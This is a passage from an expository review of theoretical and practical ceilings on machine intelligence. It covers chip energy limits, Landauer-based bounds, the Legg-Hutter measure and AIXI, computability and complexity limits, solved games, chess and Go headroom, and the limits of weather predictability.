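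| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch ($Q$) | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation ($N_T$) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation ($N$) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length ($L$) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance ($C$) | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| Supply voltage ($V$) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

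The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum because a transistor working at the minimum would be unreliable. The low figure for the number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any one time. The high figure assumes ten times as many transistors, to include those that control the calculation, and assumes that all of them switch. Wires in current chips have capacitances at the top of the range, and an industry roadmap projects no improvement in 15 years, so the lower values are optimistic.

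Ho and colleagues then repeatedly sampled values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean of the results was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, assuming that a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. That gave $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement stops before that point. The results had a standard deviation of a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

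The paper cites a finding that the efficiency of graphics chips like the H100 doubles about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years, and chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The ends of the range would give dates from the late 2030s to about 2050. The CMOS limit is therefore far more relevant to a forecast than Lloyd's, but also far less certain. The paper describes its estimate as a first attempt, and the answer depends heavily on ranges chosen by judgement.

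The estimated limit applies only to conventional CMOS chips. It excludes reversible circuits, analogue computing, optical connections and designs that calculate inside the memory. Switching to any of these could move the limit, much as 56k modems got past 36 kbit/s by using a different channel. Even at the estimated limit, a CMOS chip would use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit on each 4-bit operation, so physics allows much more efficient designs.

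A limit on operations per joule doesn't cap the total amount of computing either, because companies can buy more electricity. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, according to Ho and colleagues. Efficiency will matter more to the cost of computing if chips become much cheaper and electricity doesn't.

Power and buildings may run short much sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that advanced AI needs power, cooling, networks and data centres, which all take time to build. Its illustrative model assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the physical supply grows by about 28% a year. If twice the compute needed for AGI is available when software reaches that level, the remaining fiftyfold increase would take nearly 16 years. These numbers are assumptions, so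 the 16 years is not a forecast, but the model shows how construction could delay progress while every limit in physics was still far away.

### The missing step from operations to intelligence

None of these formulas contains a term for intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the physical limits among the constraints on even a superintelligence, but adds that they do not make it easy to predict whether such a system could, for example, cure ageing. To predict that from operations per second, a forecaster would need to know how many operations the task takes, which depends on the method.

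Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, has tried to supply the missing step. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence $I$ as a weighted sum of its scores on a list of tasks. The central assumption is that $I \le \alpha N$, where $N$ is the number of irreversible operations the system performs and $\alpha$ is a constant. Landauer's principle then gives a minimum energy:

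$$E \ge \frac{kT \ln 2}{\alpha}\, I$$

Genewein and colleagues describe Perrier's lower bounds as rigorous. This one does follow from the assumption, but it can't produce a number without a value for $\alpha$, which Perrier doesn't give. For the bound to be a true limit, $\alpha$ would have to be the intelligence per operation of the best method anyone could ever find, and working that out is as hard as the original problem.

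The assumption is also open to doubt. Perrier argues that planning and reasoning involve merging possible histories and overwriting memories, which can't be undone without additional resources. But Bennett's method shows that extra time and memory would be enough, so it isn't clear that intelligence needs irreversible operations. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear whether the approach is valid in general. A more basic problem is that another theorem in the paper, on intelligence per watt, adds a quantity divided by time to a pure number, so the limit would change if someone measured time in minutes instead of seconds.

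*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) shows how much energy use depends on the method, using a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and 1,024 solutions. One solver tries all $2^{100}$ combinations. At a billion times Landauer's minimum per operation, a typical overhead for present chips, this takes about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ joules, or the output of a one-gigawatt power station for 115 years. The other solver uses a pattern in the solutions to generate all 1,024 from ten basis vectors and a starting point, which takes about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ joules. Both solvers get the same score on the same kind of hardware, but the first uses about $10^{27}$ times as much energy, so an estimate of what a joule can achieve based only on the first solver would be far too low.

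Perrier does prove a limit on this kind of shortcut. In the paper's model of search, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the information the solver contains about the problem's structure. In the example, the solver contains about 1,100 bits, which would permit a speed-up of $2^{1100}$, but the actual speed-up is about $2^{90}$. The theorem shows that shortcuts require knowledge, but here it is far too loose to predict how much that knowledge speeds up the search. The energy needed to acquire that knowledge is tiny, and the theoretical minimum falls to zero once the training data contain enough examples to reveal the pattern.

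A physical limit can rule out a method, such as trying every possible game of chess, without ruling out the result the method was meant to achieve. Genewein and colleagues note that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every nontrivial field, including chess. Progress has come from better ways of deciding what to search.

Other attempts at a conversion have similar weaknesses. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) derives a minimum energy for drawing a conclusion from known facts, but it assumes that every step of reasoning is irreversible. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, postulates a "Semantic Constant", which limits the complexity of the rule an agent uses to predict what happens next. The limit is the agent's power divided by $kT \ln 2$, multiplied by the time available. Li argues that agents need language and logic to stay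 within it. But for a 700-watt chip working for one second, the limit is about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ bits. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and any rule it has learned can't be much more complex than the model itself. The limit is about 15 billion times larger than that, so it would hardly force an agent to use language and logic.

Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how much a model learns per joule of training. They compare two models from Pythia, a family of openly published LLMs, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Each was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model predicts a test text better, saving 0.45 bits per token, or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the extra energy yielded about 0.1 bits per joule. The Landauer scale is $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits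 per joule. The gap between these figures is less meaningful than it looks, because testing the models on two billion tokens would double the first figure without changing either model. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers make sense only relative to a particular benchmark, and that learning a lot about an environment doesn't guarantee success at achieving goals in it. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs mainly to algorithms and engineering losses, and don't consider them a sign that AI is approaching a thermodynamic limit.

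## What mathematics says about the best possible agent

Turning a limit on operations or joules into a limit on intelligence requires a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition under which intelligence has a maximum. They identified AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had already defined, as the agent that reaches it. Both researchers now work at Google DeepMind, whose 2026 report on superintelligence treats AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

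### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter compared many earlier definitions of intelligence and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

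In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess. Chess, an exam or a day's work would fit the same format, with different rules for the reward.

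The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter count only environments in which the total can't exceed 1. $E$ is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events.

$K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a typical random string of the same length requires a program about as long as the string itself.

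Each environment $\mu$ has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. The weight is about one in a thousand for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, and about one in a million for one that takes 20. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward the use of Occam's razor.

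Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. It gets a lot of reward in chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, would score higher.

### How AIXI chooses an action

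AIXI is not told which environment it is in. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, with a starting probability proportional to its weight, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose the formula that gives 58 takes 30 bits more to describe than the rule "add 2". AIXI would initially assign the simple rule a probability $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as high. The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 fit both equally well, so they would leave this ratio unchanged. If the next number were 58, the probability of the simple rule would fall to zero.

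To choose an action, AIXI works out every response it might get, every action it could take next, and so on into the future. It weighs each possible future by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. This lets it give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. AIXI also tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the information to increase its total reward, as Genewein and colleagues explain, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity.

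No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. Even if $K$ were available, planning would be infeasible, because ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each turn produce $10^{40}$ possible futures over 20 turns.

### In what sense AIXI is an upper limit

AIXI has the highest possible average over all the environments, but other agents can beat it in some of them. A toy version with only three environments shows how the average works:

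| Environment | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score | | 0.5875 | 0.2875 |

Agent A's score is $0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875$. The maximum is 0.875, for an agent that earns a reward of 1 everywhere.

Even a perfect agent may be unable to reach that maximum, because it has to act before it knows which environment it is in. Suppose instead that environment 1 gives a reward of 1 only if the first move is left, environment 2 gives 1 only if it is right, and environment 3 always gives 1. An agent that goes left scores 0.625 overall, and one that goes right scores 0.375. AIXI would go left and get no reward in environment 2, where the agent that goes right gets the full reward despite its lower overall score.

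The score is meant to reward choices that are good given the evidence, even if they sometimes turn out badly. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with another example, in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note each time, so by the 13th any sensible player says "yes", but this time the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived.

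Agents that already know something about their environment have a similar advantage. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would drive better but do worse in almost every other environment. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with an LLM's architecture and training method, or with a trained LLM only after AIXI has seen the same data. A specialised system might still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

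### The choice of reference machine

If the weights in the table are reversed, so that environment 1 has 1/8 and environment 3 has 1/2, agent A scores 0.2875 and agent B scores 0.5875. B now rates as more intelligent under this measure, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

The same thing can happen with the real score, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defining $K$ requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant. But a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

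The constant does little harm if the task is only to predict a sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that it adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence. A predictor sees the next item regardless of what it guessed, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent that avoids an action never finds out what that action would have done.

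Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to show how badly AIXI can go wrong. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", they choose a reference machine that assigns a very high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward after the agent breaks it. With suitable weights, AIXI expects less than 0.01 reward from breaking the rule, so it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. AIXI can't learn from experience that this is a mistake, because an obedient agent makes the same observations in the punishing world as in a normal one.

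An AIXI built on a strange universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured on an ordinary one. If the strange machine is used for the measurement instead, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Any other policy that a program can follow also scores near the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

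Leike and Hutter agree that their perverse machines should count as unnatural. But the objection that nobody would choose such a machine depends on a test of what is natural, and no such test is accepted. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they imitate each other, but it failed because the calculation never settles on an answer. Another option is to accept only machines that are easy to imitate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves. It accepts the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula, which leaves the weights as one choice among many.

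An older defence of AIXI, which didn't rely on the weights, was Hutter's proof that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter later showed that this is true of every agent, however stupid, because some environment always rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

### What a bounded score means

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether a maximum level of intelligence would prevent an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. It would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because the game has a perfect strategy that a faster computer can't improve on. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is far too long to carry out, so chess programs can keep getting closer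 to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter expects the real world to be vastly richer than chess, though he considers it possible that intelligence is bounded there too.

The existence of a maximum doesn't settle how large the remaining improvements would be. Hutter points out that replacing a score $I$ with $1/(1-I)$ keeps every agent in the same order. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, so progress that seemed to be levelling off seems to explode. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power, as a split second decides a race.

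AIXI is uncomputable, but Leike and Hutter use a lookup table to prove that agents that can run on a computer can get arbitrarily close to its score. If each turn's reward counts 5% less than the one before, the first 90 turns account for 99% of the total, so an agent that had memorised AIXI's choices for those turns would score within 0.01 of the maximum. But even with only two possible responses per turn, the table would need about $10^{27}$ entries, and there is no general method for filling it in, so the proof gives no practical way to get close.

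The distances on the scale also depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe one on which the first action almost entirely determines the score, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

Nobody has placed people on the scale either. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but says he can't rule it out. In principle, you could estimate an agent's score by generating random programs, using them as environments and averaging the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a test, which they called "not straightforward". An estimate would still depend on which machine ran the programs.

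### What the halting problem and Gödel's theorems rule out

Other mathematical limits don't depend on how you define intelligence. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong about that program.

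This is known as the halting problem. A checker can still be right about most of the programs people write and answer "don't know" for the rest. The same limit applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain. Genewein and colleagues call this assumption widely accepted, though the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic, and has proofs a computer can check, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. His second theorem shows that the consistency of such axioms can't be proved from the axioms themselves. A machine that reasons from a fixed set of such axioms therefore couldn't settle every mathematical question. But it might settle far more of them than people have, and it could adopt new axioms, as mathematicians sometimes do.

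*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) applies arguments of this kind to learning. For any prediction program, you can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. A program that generates this sequence need only be slightly longer than the predictor. So a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must be at least about $n$ bits long. This means a short program can't be a very powerful universal predictor, even with unlimited time and data.

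This barely constrains LLMs, which take up trillions of bits. Legg also proved that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so nobody is likely to encounter them. Given unlimited time, a single short program can learn to predict any sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to generate.

Legg's second theorem bears more directly on Evans's complaint that no theory predicts how capable LLMs will become. Once the complexity $n$ passes some threshold, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a given predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist. Legg infers that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out one strong kind of guarantee, but researchers could still have a good theory of how well LLMs will do on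 ordinary text.

Chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, however clever the forecaster. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that an agent can't in general calculate how far ahead its own predictions will hold. The paper only sketches a proof. Its claim is also about chaotic systems as a whole, so an agent might still be able to calculate this limit for a particular system, such as the weather.

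### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Computers can solve some problems in principle, but perhaps not in a reasonable time. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

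In 2006, a team that included the mathematicians David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points in the layout of a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The team's software found a short route and calculated a lower bound, a length that no route could beat. It then raised the bound until it equaled the length of the route, which proved that the route was the shortest without checking the others one by one.

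NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases a method might meet, and practical cases often have a structure that makes them much easier. An imperfect answer may also be good enough. A delivery firm, for example, would usually accept a route 1% longer than the best one. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less compute than the worst case would need.

AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve the hardest cases of a standard logic puzzle. These refutations may contain mistakes. Even a correct one wouldn't by itself give a fast method for NP-hard problems, but it would show that the puzzle can be solved faster than a limit many researchers had relied on.

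### Complexity arguments against LLM agents

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses complexity theory to argue that LLMs can't carry out tasks beyond a certain level of complexity or verify that the results are correct. The argument is based on the amount of calculation a model does when it produces an answer. The paper extends this conclusion to agents, which are LLMs that take actions to complete a task.

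An argument like this is sound for a single step of the model. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token, plus some that depend on the length of the text. If an answer takes at least $10^{15}$ operations to work out by any method, the model can't work it out while producing one token and could only recall it or guess.

But developers now train LLMs to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would let the same model perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations. The amount of calculation then depends on how long the developer lets the model run. Agents can also write a program and have an ordinary computer run it. To sort a million records, the model only has to write a few correct lines of code.

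External tools can also help with verification. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated in a single batch, many with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The LLM doesn't have to check these proofs itself, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. An LLM with tools and enough memory faces the same theoretical limits as any other computer, which are much looser than the limits on a single step.

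Longer reasoning helps only if the steps are reliable. If each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, the chain succeeds only 37% of the time. An agent that catches and corrects its mistakes can do much better. How often it does so has to be measured in experiments, because it can't be derived from complexity theory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses computability theory to argue that LLMs will always produce some false answers, but its argument doesn't cover mistakes on problems that an LLM is computationally able to solve. An invented reference in a legal document is usually a mistake of that kind.

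### AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence

In a report revised since June 2026, Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum of Legg-Hutter scores. By their definition, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI lies beyond that, as a limit that machines can approach but not reach. They say they use the measure to give their informal definitions some grounding, and they don't calculate a score for any system.

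Genewein and colleagues also use AIXI to argue that current methods might take machine intelligence much further. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner. Training an LLM to predict a huge variety of text can be seen as building a rough version of the predictor, and letting it search and plan before it acts adds a rough version of the planner. With a large enough model and a powerful enough training method, nothing in the theory prevents this approach from reaching superintelligence. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current systems are still weak at learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

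The argument has a gap, because a method that would be perfect with unlimited compute can be useless in practice, as brute-force search is in chess. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more compute, but Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady improvements in intelligence. The theory therefore gives a reason to think the ceiling is high, but no estimate of the practical ceiling for LLMs.

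AIXI is also a poor model of a real machine because it stands outside its environment and has unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are part of the world they act in. Such an agent always has less capacity than its world, so it can't model that world completely and has to keep adapting. The best agent that could exist must therefore fall short of AIXI, but this argument doesn't show by how much.

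Besides the physical limits, Genewein and colleagues list several others that would bind even a superintelligence. Experiments on living things, economies or the weather take time if nobody can simulate these systems precisely enough. Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control. The list also includes the limits from complexity theory and logic.

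As with the physical limits, they concede that none of this easily shows what a superintelligence could do, such as whether it could simulate a full human brain. The limits apply to all tasks in general, so they don't give a forecaster the best possible result on a particular task. A ceiling certainly exists under the Legg-Hutter definition, but a forecaster would need an agreed reference machine and a score for today's best system on that machine to measure the distance to it, and nobody has either.

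## Tasks whose best possible result is known or bounded

For some tasks, researchers have worked out the best result anyone could achieve. Headroom is the gap between that result and the best performance so far. Noughts and crosses has no headroom. People disagree about whether any headroom remains in predicting elections.

### Solved games

Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A computer can prove this by going through all 255,168 ways a game can unfold. It labels each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move with the best label for them. The empty board ends up labelled a draw, so no machine, however intelligent, can force a win against a player who makes no mistakes.

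Checkers, the American name for draughts on an 8-by-8 board, has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, too many to label one by one. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team at the University of Alberta began work on it in 1989, searching forward from the opening position and backward from endgames. In 2007 they announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

For the endgame of checkers, a computer labelled each of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces as a win, loss or draw for the player to move. It started with the positions where that player has no legal move, which are losses. Any other position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The computer applied these rules repeatedly until no new labels appeared, and the remaining positions were draws.

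From the opening position, the team searched forwards until the lines of play reached positions that already had labels. This took much less work than trying every game. To show that Black can avoid losing, a proof must cover every possible reply by White but only one good move for Black in each position. If each player always had 8 moves to choose from and the game lasted 20 turns, there would be $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible games, but the proof would need only $8^{10}$, or about $10^9$, of them. A second proof of the same kind shows that White can avoid losing too.

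By 1992, the best human checkers players had been close to perfect for years. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game from the 1950s, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years. In his 1992 match against Chinook, the Alberta team's program, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. A program could therefore surpass him only slightly.

You can also know the result of perfect play without knowing how to achieve it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides of a board, and a draw is impossible. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could win by placing a stone anywhere and then following that strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. The proof works for a board of any size but doesn't identify any winning moves.

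### Chess

Chess has roughly $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, and nobody has solved it. By working backward from finished games, researchers have built endgame tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The tables cover about 420 trillion positions, but a game starts with 32 pieces. One position in the tables is a forced win that takes 549 moves, longer than any plan a person could follow.

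The main evidence about the opening position in chess is how often strong players draw. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind had their program AlphaZero play thousands of games against itself. About 88% were draws at one second per move, and about 98% at one minute per move. These results fit the belief of most experts that perfect play leads to a draw, but they don't prove it, because a program that plays itself may have a weakness that neither side exploits.

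Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Magnus Carlsen's record human rating is 2,882. The best programs are rated around 3,600, although mostly from games against other programs, so the two scales may not match exactly. Taken at face value, a gap of 718 points means that Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6%.

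Howey points out in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* that chess programs overtook people and then improved more slowly as their ratings approached a level a little above 3,500. He suspects that intelligence in general has a similar limit, some way above the human level. But the rating scale could cause much of this slowdown. Suppose a perfect player met one of today's best programs, won 2% of the games and drew the rest. Its score would be 0.51, a rating difference of only 7 points. If it won 20% and drew the rest, the difference would be 70 points. Once nearly every game is a draw, a player's understanding can improve a great deal while its rating hardly rises. For this reason, organisers of computer tournaments now start games from lopsided openings, where one side has a real chance of losing.

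Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimated the rating of a perfect chess player. He compared players' ratings with the average size of their mistakes, as judged by a chess program, and extended the line to zero mistakes. His estimates were roughly 3,400 to 3,600. The best programs have reached those ratings and kept improving, so either the relationship isn't a straight line or the programs' ratings are on a different scale from the ones he used.

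Perfect players can have different ratings. A player who chose at random among all the moves that keep a draw would never lose, but would often draw against weaker opponents. An imperfect program that sets difficult problems for its opponents could easily get a higher rating. The best possible result against a perfect opponent is probably a draw, but against people it depends on the mistakes they make.

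### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The game has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and researchers have solved it only on very small boards. On a 5-by-5 grid, for example, the first player can take the whole board.

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so differences in skill can be measured in stones. Before 2016, professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they called the god of Go. Two or three was a common answer, and some said they would want four if their lives depended on the game.

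DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. A later version, Master, won all 60 games it played online against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, then won 89 of 100 games against Master. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, a two-stone handicap and still won. One game isn't much evidence, but it suggests that a two-stone handicap would not be enough for a top human to beat a perfect player, who must be at least as strong as Fine Art. Three or four stones may also be too few.

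Go programs were also further from perfect play than their results against professionals suggested. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest publicly available Go programs, which could beat any professional in normal play. Their program won more than 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge whether large ring-shaped groups of stones were safe. KataGo's millions of games against itself had not revealed this weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

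### Weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. If small errors all doubled at the same fixed rate, better measurements could always extend the forecast a little further.

As a simplified example, suppose a forecast error takes 7 days to spread from weather features 1,000 kilometres wide to the whole map, 3.5 days to spread from features of 500 kilometres to those of 1,000, and half as long with each further halving of size. The total is $7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots$, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the feature in which the error began. If this is right, measuring the atmosphere ten times more finely would hardly extend the range of forecasts.

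Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the traditional two-week limit on useful weather forecasts, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little higher. One group calculated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, two runs of a detailed model from almost identical starting points stayed recognisably alike for about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Today's best forecasts are useful for roughly ten days, so by these estimates they could be extended by about a week.

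Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would give a good forecast for much longer. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, and repeating this produces a forecast of any length. They ran a forecast from a recorded starting state in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly, and ran the forecast again. They began by matching two days of weather and extended the period three days at a time.

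They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, matching 14 days of weather each time. The error after ten days fell by an average of 86%, and always by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times they matched 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as the ordinary ones were after five. They met a common standard for useful forecasts until day 27.5, and were measurably better than ordinary forecasts until day 33.

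Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. That would probably be very difficult. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments had to be too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and weather instruments are far less precise than that.

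It is also unclear whether the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth. An adjustment can improve a forecast by correcting an error in the measurements, or by cancelling out an error that GraphCast will make later. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather. After four days, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and had made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two starting times and leaves out some of the variables. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments combine both kinds of correction. Their earlier study had found similar improvements in both models, but it covered only one heatwave.

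There is also doubt about the butterfly effect itself. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent a single thunderstorm. It is chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day, but it lacks the much faster growth at small scales that Lorenz's argument depends on. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may also have only a weak effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere. Alternatively, GraphCast may leave out something that makes the atmosphere harder to predict. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) has a subtitle about the same question, whether these are features or bugs of accurate AI weather models.

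The experiment therefore weakens the case for a hard two-week limit but does not establish a new one. A limit that scientists have accepted for half a century can still depend on assumptions about the system that nobody has been able to test directly.

### Forecasting world events

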